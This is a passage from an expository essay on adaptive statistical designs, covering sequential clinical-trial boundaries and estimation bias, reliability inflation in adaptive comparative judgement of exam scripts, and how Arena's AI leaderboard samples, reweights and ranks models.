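A single test after 500 votes would need 54.4%. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is almost as lenient by the last look, because it makes stopping at the first look nearly impossible. To have a 90% chance of detecting a given difference, a five-look O'Brien–Fleming design needs a maximum sample about 3% larger than a single test's, while Pocock's needs one about 21% larger. But Pocock's design stops sooner when the difference is real. If the difference is as large as the researchers planned for, the average sample under Pocock's design is about 31% smaller than a single test's, compared with 25% smaller under O'Brien–Fleming.

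The same constants give confidence intervals that account for the repeated looks. After 200 votes and a win rate of 59%, the usual margin of error is 6.8 percentage points. Replacing 1.96 with 2.413 widens it to 8.4 points. In about 95% of evaluations, these wider intervals contain the true win rate at every look, even if the evaluator ignores the stopping rule and continues.

Both boundaries assume a fixed number of evenly spaced looks, and real committees don't meet that regularly. Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed a more flexible method in 1983. They treat the 5% as a budget and fix in advance a spending function, which gives the part of the budget that the trial may have used by the time a share t of the planned data is in. A spending function that closely imitates O'Brien–Fleming is

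α(t) = 4 − 4Φ(2.241/√t)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At the halfway point it allows 0.003, so the threshold there is 2.96 and the final one is 1.97. If the committee meets late, with 60% of the data in, it may spend 0.0076. The thresholds then become 2.67 and 1.98, and the overall rate is still 5%.

The dates of the looks can change for practical reasons but must not depend on the results. A team that adds a look because the last one came close to the boundary loses the guarantee. E-processes remove this restriction.

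### How early stopping inflates the estimate

A stopping boundary controls false positives, but the estimate from a trial that stops early is too high. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 mmHg more than a placebo. The researchers look at the data halfway through, when the standard error of the difference is 5 mmHg, and plan to look again at the end. They use Pocock's threshold for two looks, 2.178. They stop early for benefit only if the observed difference exceeds 10.9 mmHg, so the estimate from every such trial is more than double the true effect.

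This happens in about 12% of repetitions, and the average difference reported in them is 13.3 mmHg. The trials that continue to the end average 4.4 mmHg, which is a little too low because the trials whose first halves happened to show the largest differences have already stopped. The average over all repetitions is 5.5 mmHg.

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of bias. The unconditional bias is the average error over every way the trial could have gone, which is 0.5 mmHg in this example. The conditional bias is the average error among trials that ended in the same way, which is 8.3 mmHg for those that stopped early. Someone pooling the results of many trials may care mostly about the unconditional bias, but a doctor reading about one trial that stopped early has more reason to worry about the conditional bias.

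*Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (Robertson et al., 2021) reviews the available corrections and sorts them into estimators that remove the bias and those that only reduce it. The table shows the estimates several of these methods would give if the blood pressure trial stopped early with an observed difference of 13 mmHg.

| Estimator | What it aims for | Estimate (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
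| Ordinary average | No correction | 13.0 |
| Minimum-variance unbiased | Correct on average over all trials | 13.0 |
| Median unbiased | Too high as often as too low | 13.0 |
| Bias-adjusted | Less bias over all trials | 12.0 |
| Conditional maximum likelihood | Allows for the trial having stopped early | 2.8 |

Two of the unbiased estimators leave the estimate of 13 unchanged. The minimum-variance one starts from the average of the first half of the trial, which is unbiased because the researchers always collect that half. It then replaces this average with its expected value given the final data and the stopping point. In a trial that stopped halfway, the final data are the first-half data, so the estimate doesn't change. In trials that continued, the estimator lowers the mean estimate from 4.4 to 3.9. This removes the unconditional bias, but estimates from trials that stopped early are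 still too high on average.

The median unbiased estimate is the true effect that would give a result at least this extreme half the time, counting an earlier stop for benefit as more extreme than a later one. For a trial that stopped at the first look, this is also the observed value. The bias-adjusted estimate is the true effect that equals the observed 13 mmHg once its expected unconditional bias is added. This gives 12.0 mmHg, where the expected bias is about 1.0 mmHg.

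Conditional maximum likelihood finds the true effect that best explains a 13, given that only results above 10.9 lead to an early stop. The estimate is 2.8, since even a weak drug would have to show at least 10.9 to stop early. But this estimate is very sensitive to the observed result. An observed 14 would give 8, and an observed 12 would give −9, meaning that the drug raises blood pressure. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022), the practical companion to the review, warns that conditional estimators can have larger standard errors and recommends choosing the perspective to suit the trial's design. It also recommends considering bias from the planning stage onwards and comparing the bias and variance of the candidate estimators.

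### Shifting patients towards the better treatment

Response-adaptive randomisation is the general name for designs like play-the-winner. Their appeal is that more of the patients in the trial get the better treatment. Critics argue that with two treatments this benefit is smaller than it looks, because an uneven split makes the comparison less precise, so the trial needs more patients.

Suppose 60% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. A trial with 100 patients on each would have 100 deaths on average. If three quarters of the patients get the new treatment, the trial needs about 267 patients for the same precision and would have about 120 deaths on average. The average risk of death falls from 50% to 45%, but more people die before the trial ends. A nine-to-one split requires nearly three times as many patients as an even one. In 2011 the statisticians Edward Korn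 and Boris Freidlin compared designs that shift allocation towards the better-performing treatment with fixed randomisation, and found modest or no benefit to the patients in the trial.

This calculation leaves out patients treated outside the trial. If 67 people would have been treated outside the smaller trial, some of them would also have died, and the number would depend on which treatment they got. The argument for adaptive allocation is strongest when the disease is so rare that most patients take part, or when a trial has several new treatments and can move patients away from the ones that are clearly failing. But a trial with even allocation and a stopping boundary also protects patients, because it can end as soon as the difference is clear.

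Shifting allocation also makes a trial vulnerable to drift, as it does a bandit experiment. Suppose two treatments are equally good, but survival on both rises from 40% in the first half of a trial to 50% in the second as nursing care improves. The trial splits its first 200 patients evenly. By luck one treatment is ahead, so it gets 160 of the next 200. Its expected survival rate over the whole trial is 46.2%, against 42.9% for the other, solely because a larger share of its patients were treated in the second half.

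### Old controls and new arms

The same problem affects platform trials, which add new treatments over the years and compare them with a shared control group. Non-concurrent controls are the control patients who joined before a given treatment entered the trial. Analysts may want to use them because the data already exist and would narrow the confidence interval.

Suppose the trial has 200 control patients from its first period, when 40% recovered, and 200 from its second, when 50% did. A new treatment with no effect is added in the second period, and 50% of its 200 patients recover. Compared with all 400 controls, of whom 45% recovered, the treatment appears to add five percentage points. A test at the 5% level would give a false positive about 21% of the time. With four times as many patients in every group, the error rate would be about 64%, because the drift stays the same while the standard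 error halves.

Comparing each treatment only with the control patients who joined at the same time removes this error. The batch-wise method of Zhang and colleagues uses the same idea. In the example, using only the concurrent controls raises the standard error modestly, from about 4.3 to 5 percentage points. Analysts can recover some of that precision by keeping the old controls and adding a term for each period to the model. This adjustment is valid only if time affects all the treatments equally on the scale of the model. It fails if, for example, a new variant of a disease makes one drug less effective than the others.

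The second phase of the Boston ECMO trial had no concurrent controls. The doctors gave ECMO to 20 more infants, of whom 19 survived, and compared them with the ten conventionally treated infants from the first phase. The difference in survival was large enough that drift is an unlikely explanation. Two similar AI models would rarely differ by enough for an evaluator to rule out drift in the same way.

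### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its current guidance on adaptive trials in 2019. It defines an adaptive design as one that allows changes based on accumulating data, provided they were planned before the researchers saw comparative results. The FDA expects sponsors to control the chance of a wrong conclusion, estimate the treatment effect reliably, and show how the design would perform, by simulation if no formula is available. The FDA also considers it desirable to report estimates that reduce or remove bias, although Robertson and colleagues found that research on adaptive designs had paid much more attention to false positives than to bias.

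The guidance also tries to stop interim results from leaking. Investigators who can work out that a drug is doing well may start choosing or treating patients differently. Even a change in the sample size can reveal this, because the sponsor may have calculated it from the observed effect. GMP Compliance's *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials* describes one suggested remedy, which is to withhold the new sample size from hospitals and tell them only that the trial has not yet reached its enrolment target.

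The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates drug rules between regulators, is preparing a common guideline called E20. The draft it endorsed in June 2025, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (ICH, 2025), accepts that adaptive designs can speed up drug development without lowering standards. Its principles are close to the FDA's, but it also addresses how the adaptive trial fits into the drug's wider development programme. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies praised the guideline overall but complained that sponsors would have to work harder to justify an adaptive design than a conventional one.

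E20 was probably still a draft at the end of November 2026. The FDA published *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) for comment in September 2025, labelled "Not for implementation". The ICH's members met in June 2026 and adopted one final guideline, an annex on good clinical practice, according to *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026) from Swissmedic, the Swiss drug regulator. They met again on 17 and 18 November. GMP Publishing's *ICH*, a trade news page, reports that they finalised a guideline on drug stability "among other things" and does not mention E20.

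### Using trial methods in AI evaluation

An AI evaluator can copy the written plan almost unchanged. Before collecting any votes, the evaluator records the target quantity, the rule for choosing comparisons, the dates of the looks, the stopping threshold and the estimate to publish. A developer who checks a new model's win rate after every 500 votes can use the Pocock or O'Brien–Fleming thresholds directly, provided the sampling stays even. If the sampling is also adaptive, the test statistic needs a correction such as augmented weighting before those thresholds apply.

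Concurrent comparison is easier with models than with patients. A hospital can't treat last year's patients again, but an evaluator can run last year's model on today's prompts and show its answers to today's voters, as long as the developer still makes the model available. The ethical reason for shifting the allocation is also much weaker, because a voter who sees a bad cover letter loses only a minute. A platform can therefore keep comparing weak models in a way that the Michigan doctors could not.

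The boundaries are harder to apply to a public leaderboard. A spending function depends on the share of the planned data collected so far, and a leaderboard that never closes has no planned total. A trial protocol also names its treatments at the start, whereas developers keep releasing models. Adding five models to a leaderboard of 129 creates 655 new pairs, none of which an earlier plan could have listed.

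Most trials also name one primary outcome, such as survival, and apply the 5% limit to that. AI developers tend to report results for many categories, such as coding, mathematics and writing in several languages. If an evaluator used a correct five-look boundary for each of 20 independent categories, and the two models were equally good in all of them, the chance of at least one false claim would still be 64%.

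## Exam marking by adaptive comparison: reliability figures that were too high

Examiners who mark essays against a list of criteria differ in how strict they are. In comparative judgement, an examiner reads two pieces of students' work, called scripts, and only decides which is better. A strict examiner and a lenient one can agree on that even if they would give different marks. Software then uses many such decisions from a panel of examiners to fit a Bradley-Terry score to each script. The scores are in logits, and a script that scores one logit higher than another has odds of about 2.7 to 1 of being judged the better of the two.

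The British assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt developed adaptive comparative judgement to reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes an early trial at Goldsmiths, University of London. In 2009, 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons of 357 design and technology portfolios, covering less than 6% of the possible pairs. The software paired portfolios at random in the first round. In the next three rounds, it matched portfolios with the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After that, it refitted the scores every round and looked for pairs about 0.67 logits apart, which gives the stronger portfolio odds of about 2 to 1 of winning.

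Close pairs are attractive because their results are hard to predict. If one side wins with probability p, the comparison adds p(1 − p) units of information about the scores. This is highest for an even match, at 0.25, and falls to 0.22 at odds of 2 to 1 and 0.05 at 20 to 1. The trial stopped after 17 rounds with a reported reliability of 0.95, which is very high for exam marking. Pollitt set out the full method in 2012.

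### Scale separation reliability

That 0.95 is a scale separation reliability, or SSR:

SSR = (S² − MSE) / S²

S² is the variance of the fitted scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. Assessment researchers read the SSR as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. In the Goldsmiths trial, the scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical standard error of 0.67, which gives an SSR of 0.95. If the standard deviation had been 1.5 with the same errors, the SSR would have been 0.80. Anything that spreads the scores further apart therefore raises the SSR, whether or not the judges have supplied better information.

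The standard errors have a weakness of their own. Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, give the usual formula for one script:

standard error = 1 / √(Σ p(1 − p))

The sum is over the script's comparisons. The formula assumes that the opponents' scores are known exactly, and it gives the smallest errors when the two scripts in every comparison appear evenly matched, which adaptive pairing is designed to produce.

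### How luck stretches the scale

Suppose four scripts are equally good, so that every comparison is a coin toss. The first round produces two winners and two losers. If the second round matches winner with winner and loser with loser, one script is certain to finish with two wins and another with none. If each winner instead meets the loser of the other match, both winners have a one-in-four chance of losing together, which would leave all four scripts with one win and the same score.

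A script's score also depends on which others it has beaten, so two wins count for more if one was against another winner. Bradley-Terry scores for unbeaten scripts are infinite unless the software corrects for this, and a common correction counts two wins out of two as 1.7. With that correction, the variance of the four scores averages 1.44 when winners meet winners and 0.88 when they meet losers, although the true variance is zero.

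The same thing happens round after round in a real session. A mediocre script wins a few early comparisons by luck and gets a high provisional score. The software then matches it with other high scorers instead of the ordinary scripts that would have shown the score to be wrong. One of the two high scorers must win, and its score rises again because it has beaten a supposedly strong opponent. The scores of unlucky scripts fall in the same way. The scores spread out while the calculated standard errors stay small, so the SSR rises.

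Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, point out that a given set of results produces the same fitted scores whether the pairing was adaptive or random. But adaptive pairing makes results that produce extreme scores more likely. They simulated 100 scripts whose true scores had a standard deviation of 2, with 20 comparisons per script, and ran each set-up 1,000 times. Under random pairing, the usual corrected fit recovered the true scores well. Under Swiss pairing, the same fit scored strong scripts too high and weak ones too low.

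The clearest test is to simulate judges who choose at random, because their choices reflect no real differences between scripts and the SSR should be close to zero. Tom Bramley of the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment ran such simulations, and *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reported that random judgements could produce an SSR above 0.8 when the pairing was adaptive. With 20 evenly matched comparisons per script, the standard error is about 0.45, so an SSR of 0.8 requires the estimated script scores to have a standard deviation of about 1. The fitted model would then predict that a script one standard deviation above average beats a script one standard deviation below average 88% of the time, when the real figure is 50%.

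In the bandit experiments and clinical trials, the usual worry was that an estimate would be slightly off or an interval would miss the true value too often. In adaptive comparison, noise raised the SSR, the statistic that should have fallen because of it. Examiners also use the SSR to decide how many comparisons they need, so an inflated value can lead them to stop before the scores are reliable.

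### The same essays, paired two ways

Pollitt objected that Bramley's simulations did not represent real assessments. Bramley and Sylvia Vitello replied that Pollitt had taken a "realistic" spread of quality from earlier adaptive studies, whose spread was itself in dispute. They also collected real data, using 150 essays from the GCSE English exam, which students in England take at 16.

Eighteen examiners compared the essays in adaptively chosen pairs, with about 14 comparisons per essay. Sixteen other examiners compared the same essays in random pairs, with about 13 comparisons per essay. The first panel also compared every possible pair from 20 of the essays, so earlier results could not influence the pairing. This let the researchers measure how far the adaptive scale had stretched.

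Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, reported a scale separation reliability (SSR) of 0.97 for adaptive pairing. It fell to 0.82 with the all-play-all comparisons, and random pairing gave 0.70. They later revised the two lower figures to 0.84 and 0.72. With an SSR of 0.97, 3% of the variation in scores is attributed to noise, compared with 16% for an SSR of 0.84.

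The corrected 0.84 is still higher than 0.72, so adaptive pairing may have improved precision somewhat, although the panels were different and the adaptive one made slightly more comparisons. That gain doesn't appear in the correlations with the principal examiner's ordinary marks, which were slightly higher for random pairing than for adaptive pairing, whether the marks were for the same essay or a different one.

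The adaptive algorithm in this study began with random pairs and gradually moved to closely matched ones, yet the SSR still reached 0.97. Keeping a random share of pairs throughout the session should help more, because scripts that had won by luck would still be compared with ordinary ones. An analyst could also fit the random pairs separately as a check, but with 14 comparisons per essay, a 10% share gives an average of only 1.4 random comparisons per essay, far too few for a useful separate ranking.

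### Fixing the scores

Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed these essays to see whether a better fit could undo the stretching. The table shows the standard deviation of the scores.

| Fit | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| As originally reported | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| Common correction | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Pairwise correction, α = 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Pairwise correction, α = 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

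The common correction adjusts each script's total number of wins. The pairwise correction instead adds a small fraction of a win and of a loss for each script against every other script, which supplies weak evidence about pairs that were never compared. It works much better on the adaptive data. But the right strength depends on how adaptive the pairing was, and α = 0.5 shrinks the randomly paired scores too much. An examiner with only the adaptive data would have had trouble knowing which row to trust.

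Their other remedy is a bootstrap. The analyst simulates new sessions from the fitted scores with the same pairing algorithm, measures how much the simulations exaggerate the spread of scores, and subtracts that bias. This removed most of the bias when tested in simulations. Hamilton and Tawn could not try it on the English essays because the details of the pairing algorithm were no longer available.

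Verhavert and colleagues change the pairing instead. They score a reference set of scripts using largely random pairs, then fix those scores. They compare each new script only with reference scripts whose scores are close to its provisional score. A lucky win can still lead to a new script being paired with a higher-scoring reference script, but that script's score is fixed, so errors can't build on each other. In their tests, this method needed fewer comparisons than semi-random pairing and didn't inflate the spread of scores. The drawback is the work of scoring the reference set, which had 140 scripts in one study and 200 in another.

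### A second panel, and wider gaps

The most direct check on an SSR is to have two panels of judges rank the same work separately and correlate their scores. If both panels have a reliability of 0.95 and apply the same standards, the correlation should also be about 0.95. Kimbell reports two mathematics studies with SSRs around 0.9 and correlations of 0.86 and 0.87, about as high as expected. But when two panels ranked International Baccalaureate essays on the theory of knowledge, the SSR was 0.95 and the correlation only 0.64. Panels can disagree about what makes a good philosophical essay, so the algorithm may not explain the whole gap.

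A version that needs only one session splits the judges into halves and correlates the scores from each half. This works well with random pairing. In an adaptive session, one half's decisions affect which pairs the other half sees, so the same early chance results can influence both sets of scores and make the correlation too high.

In response to the International Baccalaureate result, Rangel-Smith and Lynch, researchers at the company behind the Goldsmiths software, simulated 100 scripts over 40 rounds. They found that the SSR was most inflated in the first ten rounds and when judges were inconsistent. In 2018 they recommended pairing scripts at least 1.5 to 2.5 logits apart and not trusting the SSR before round 15 with a 1.5-logit gap, or round 12 with a 2.5-logit gap. Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 logits and 15 rounds seemed sensible, but also asked whether adaptivity was "worth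 it".

A comparison between scripts 1.5 logits apart gives about 60% of the maximum information. Random pairs give roughly 50% on average if the scripts' true standard deviation is 1.9, which Bramley considers realistic, and roughly 60% if it is 1.5, which is about what the combined English essay data suggest. The safer form of adaptive pairing therefore loses most of its advantage over random pairing, and No More Marking, which runs the largest comparative judgement platform, stopped developing its own adaptive scheme.

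RM Compare, the current version of the Goldsmiths software, kept a controlled form of adaptivity. Its *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* acknowledges that the inflation was real but says it has been fixed. It cites a spoken-language study in which high SSRs came with strong split-half reliability and close agreement with expert ratings. It suggests planning for about ten comparisons per script, monitoring the SSR during the session and adding rounds only if it is below 0.8. A session could therefore end before the 12 to 15 rounds that Rangel-Smith and Lynch considered necessary for trusting the SSR. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* (2022) recommends 41 comparisons per script, because estimating the variance of the scores accurately takes many comparisons.

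### Bayesian pairing and language-model judges

Newer methods reduce the problem by using Bayesian estimates of the scores. They start from a prior distribution, which pulls extreme scores towards the middle when there is little data, and they report the remaining uncertainty as a posterior distribution. Since the fit doesn't depend on how the pairs were chosen, the posterior is right on average under any pairing rule if the prior and the Bradley-Terry model are both correct.

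Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, use this approach for student work. Before each comparison, their software calculates what either result would do to the posterior for every candidate pair. It then picks the pair expected to change the ranking most, reduce the uncertainty about ranks most, or separate the scores most, depending on the strategy. They replace the SSR with posterior separation reliability:

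PSR = 1 − (average posterior variance) / (variance of the posterior means)

This formula is cautious. The prior has already pulled the posterior means together, so dividing by their variance exaggerates the share of noise. If the model is right and 80% of the variation is real, the PSR is 0.75.

Jayasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive selection can bias the estimates. They prove that the scores converge to the true values if every pair keeps receiving some minimum share of the comparisons, which an exploration rate can guarantee. But 150 essays form 11,175 pairs, and the adaptive English study had about 1,080 comparisons, so most pairs were never compared. The proof describes long-run behavior and doesn't establish how accurate the PSR is in a session of that size.

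In the simulations, the PSR rose as the rankings became more accurate. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out inflation, because an inflated coefficient can also rise with accuracy. The strategy that separates the scores most needs particular care, because it chooses pairs to raise essentially the same figure that users would read as evidence of reliability.

pairwiseLLM, a software package for the statistical language R, applies adaptive pairing with a language model as the judge. With 100 items it devotes 16% of its choices to exploration, and half that once the ranking looks settled. These choices are not uniformly random. The software picks an item that has had few comparisons and usually gives it the opponent with the closest score, so much of the exploration still depends on earlier results.

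The package calculates reliability as the variance of the posterior means divided by that variance plus the average posterior variance. It can stop collecting judgements once reliability reaches 0.90 and the scores have a correlation of at least 0.95 with those from two fits earlier. Both checks use the same adaptively collected judgements, and the later fit includes all the data from the earlier one, so a high correlation between their scores is weak evidence that the ranking is correct. The package's documentation says that passing these checks does not prove that it is.

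The prior also matters if the judge can't tell the items apart. Because it gives true scores a standard deviation of about 1, a judge choosing at random would still produce a reliability of roughly 0.45 after 20 comparisons per item, even with random pairing. That is well below 0.90, but adaptive pairing could push it higher. A developer can measure the effect by running the software with a simulated random judge before paying for real comparisons. A second ranking from random pairs and a different language model also costs much less than a second panel of examiners.

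## Arena: a public leaderboard that samples some models more than others

Arena also uses the Bradley-Terry model, but it collects votes continuously and adds new models every week. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and two other universities launched the site, which later became a company, LMArena, and has been called Arena since early 2026. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models. A public log running to August 2024 contains 1.8 million votes on 129 models.

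*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) describes a set-up in which Arena fixed Mixtral 8x7B's score at 1,114 points and scored the other models relative to it. A tie counted as half a win for each side. One unit of log-odds is about 174 points, so a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time.

### The 2024 method

To reach precise scores with fewer votes, Chiang and colleagues picked the next pair according to how much one more vote would shrink that pair's confidence interval:

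probability of showing a pair ∝ √(V/n) − √(V/(n+1))

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has, V is its estimated variance, and ∝ means "proportional to". With equal variances, a pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to be sampled as one with 400. If V is the variance of a single vote, an evenly matched pair is only 1.7 times as likely to be sampled as a pair with the same number of votes in which one model wins 90% of the time. The rule is adaptive because V depends on earlier results, but in practice it mostly evens out the counts.

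The votes then go into two estimates. The first is the win matrix, a table of the win rate for every pair:

estimate = (1/T) × Σ H × 1{pair shown} / P

T is the total number of votes on all pairs, H is 1 if the chosen model of the pair wins and 0 if it loses, and P is the platform's probability of picking the pair at that moment. The second is the Bradley-Terry fit, which weights each vote by 1/P. P has no time index in the formula for this fit, as if the platform drew every pair from one fixed distribution.

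Treating the weights as extra votes would make the standard errors too small. Suppose a pair has 100 evenly split votes, each with a weight of 10. A formula that counted these as 1,000 votes would give the gap between the two models' scores a standard error of 11 points. Chiang and colleagues use "sandwich" standard errors, which are based on how far the actual votes scatter around the fitted probabilities. These give 35 points, the correct figure for 100 votes. Sandwich errors also remain valid in large samples when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, although they then describe the uncertainty about the best-fitting scores, not about any real pair's win rate.

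### What the 2024 simulations tested

To compare sampling rules, Chiang and colleagues fitted scores to 213,576 real votes and simulated new votes from those scores. Estimating the win matrix to a precision of 0.2 took 4,400 votes with the adaptive rule and 6,800 with random sampling, or 54% more. Estimating the scores to a precision of 0.3 took 16,400 votes with the adaptive rule and 17,200 with random sampling, or only 5% more. The adaptive rule is designed to shrink each pair's own interval, but a model's score also depends on its votes against all the other models. This is probably why the reduction in votes was much smaller for the scores, which are what the leaderboard publishes.

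This experiment measured the width of the intervals. Chiang and colleagues checked coverage in a separate simulation, under much easier conditions than Arena's. They drew true scores at random between 0 and 1, generated votes from an exact Bradley-Terry model, and repeated this 20 times. Coverage was about right regardless of the number of models. They do not mention adaptive sampling in this simulation, and because the votes followed an exact Bradley-Terry model, uneven sampling could not have changed the scores being estimated anyway.

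The simulation also ran only twenty trials, so if one model's interval had a true coverage of 90%, the observed coverage could easily be 80% or 100%. All simulated scores were between 0 and 1, so no model could beat another more than 73% of the time, whereas GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of a sample of real votes against Llama-2-13B.

The 2024 experiments therefore never combined adaptive sampling with a misspecified Bradley-Terry model. Sargent and colleagues later simulated this combination and found that unweighted intervals kept their coverage under the 2024 rule, which samples almost evenly, but lost it under a rule that favours the leading models.

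### Present sampling, weights and intervals

Arena's policy of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gives public models a "typically uniform" chance of selection, with extra sampling of new and leading models. At least one model in every battle must be publicly available, and at least 20% of battles are between public models only. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. Arena explained in 2025 that it shows the best models more often to improve the user's experience.

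Sampling some models more often creates a larger imbalance among pairs than among individual models. If each leading model is three times as likely to come up as each of the others, a given pair of leaders meets about nine times as often as a given pair of non-leaders. The sampling is still adaptive, because earlier votes determine which models are leading.

The same policy states that "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set, the Arena scores remain unbiased", because the fit reweights the votes. Since 23 July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the fit has weighted each battle in inverse proportion to how often such battles appear. The intervals became wider, so more models tied.

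On the same day, Arena stopped using the bootstrap, which refits the scores to many resampled copies of the votes, and switched to a closed-form calculation based on the central limit theorem. The two methods gave nearly the same intervals. Chiang and colleagues had already reported choosing sandwich intervals in 2024, so their paper did not reliably describe what the site did between then and the switch. Outsiders can now check more of this because LMArena's *Arena-Rank* makes the ranking code public.

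### Rank spreads

Arena publishes a rank spread, its version of a rank set, next to each score. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower end of its own.

In the example scores published with Arena-Rank, Grok 4 had a score of 1,093 and a 95% interval from 1,078.4 to 1,108.3. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval, which started at 1,117.6, was entirely above that range, so Grok 4's best rank was 2. Among the ten models listed, seven others had intervals that extended above 1,078.4, so its worst rank was 8. Its raw rank, based on its score alone, was 3.

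Arena's rank spreads use each model's ordinary interval, whereas Chiang and colleagues built their ranks from intervals that all contain the true scores at once with the stated probability. For 50 models, their chi-squared method makes each 95% interval about four times as wide. They called the method conservative, and a simpler Bonferroni correction would make the intervals only 1.7 times as wide.

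Checking whether two intervals overlap is a strict test for a single pair. If two models are equally good, independent 95% intervals of equal width fail to overlap only 0.6% of the time. But a leaderboard has many pairs. With ten equally good models, at least one pair of intervals fails to overlap about 15% of the time, and with 100 models this almost always happens. The family-wise error rate for the whole table is therefore well above the 5% a reader might expect.

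Even so, the spreads can be very wide. Sargent and colleagues looked at Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 and found that the top model's rank set ran from 1 to 29. The top five models averaged 27 possible ranks each.

### Three models that beat each other in a circle

In the rock-paper-scissors example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. This example shows how much the weights matter and what their drawbacks are. Suppose 80% of votes compare A with B and 10% compare each of the other two pairs.

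Set C's score to zero. The fit must then put A and B the same distance from C on opposite sides, at s and −s in log-odds. Matching A's expected wins to the model's prediction gives

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.8 × σ(2s) + 0.1 × σ(s)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The solution is s = 0.166, so A finishes 0.332 above B, or 58 points. The table shows the scores in points, with the 95% margin of error on the gap between A and B after 10,000 votes.

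| Sampling and fit | A | C | B | Margin on the A–B gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 0 | 0 | 0 | ± 9 |
| 80/10/10, unweighted | +29 | 0 | −29 | ± 7 |
| 80/10/10, weighted by pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | ± 11 |

The unweighted fit is the most precise, but it is the only one that estimates the wrong target. It also predicts that A will beat C 54% of the time, although A loses 60% of those battles.

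Weighting restores the equal scores but makes the margin of error 50% wider, because it relies heavily on the 2,000 votes that involve C. The weights also have to be calculated for each pair of models. If the software instead divided each vote by the product of the two models' total appearances, A would still finish about 24 points above B. Arena's changelog describes weighting by how often battles appear. The Arena-Rank announcement is less specific and refers to fair treatment for models with fewer battles.

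### How badly the model fits real votes

Cycles seem to be a minor problem on the real leaderboard. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed the log of 1.8 million votes and found a different misfit, which is that people judge related models more decisively than the scores imply. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

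Bakshi and colleagues explain this with an old idea from choice theory. When two answers are nearly alike, voters compare them on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more reliably. The vote depends more on taste when the answers are very different. Bakshi and colleagues measured the effect by multiplying the score gap between two models by a factor that depended on how the models were related. The factor was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different-sized models within one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same developer. A factor of 1.37 raises a predicted 70% win rate to 76%.

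Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard. More flexible statistical models that allow cycles predicted new votes hardly any better than plain Bradley-Terry. An uneven schedule is therefore unlikely to reorder Arena's ranking drastically. It could still swap models with adjacent ranks, and for a developer comparing a new version with the old one, direct votes between the two are a better guide than the gap between their scores.

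In the same analysis of the 2024 log, the pairs' results varied 1.71 times as much around the fitted model as independent votes would. Part of the extra variation comes from the misfit just described. If another part comes from individual users casting many similar votes, intervals that treat every vote as independent are too narrow, and weighting by pair does not widen them enough.

### Does reweighting keep the scores unbiased?

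Arena's claim is roughly right if each pair of models has a constant win rate and plenty of votes, and the weights are set by pair. Under those conditions, the weights can be based on how many times each pair appeared instead of the true sampling probabilities, and this often works better.

Suppose the platform shows a pair with probability 0.02 in each of 10,000 battles. The expected number of votes on that pair is 200, but it gets 220, and one model wins 132 of them. Dividing by the observed count gives a win rate of 60%. The win-matrix formula uses the sampling probability instead and gives 132 / (0.02 × 10,000), or 66%, because it divides the wins from all 220 votes by the expected 200. If the true rate is 60%, the standard deviation of the estimate is 3.5 percentage points using the observed count and 5.4 using the sampling probability.

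Using counts instead of the exact probabilities brings back the small bias that Nie and colleagues found in adaptively collected averages. This bias shrinks as votes accumulate, so Arena's scores are unbiased only in large samples. This would be true even with the exact probabilities, because fitted scores are not simple averages of the votes.

Only 2,650 of the 8,256 possible model pairs in the 2024 log had at least 50 decisive votes. Weighting every pair equally would give a pair with five votes as much influence as one with 5,000. A platform can limit the weights on pairs with few votes to keep the scores stable, but then those pairs no longer count equally.

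Some pairs of models have no votes. Arena's policy rules out battles between two unreleased models, and a retired model is never compared with one that arrives later. The Decoder reported in 2025 that critics had counted 205 deactivated models out of 243. These pairs have a sampling probability of zero, so there are no votes to reweight. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that the fit instead relies on transitivity, inferring the result from opponents that the two models have in common. In the circle of three, that inference would give the wrong winner.

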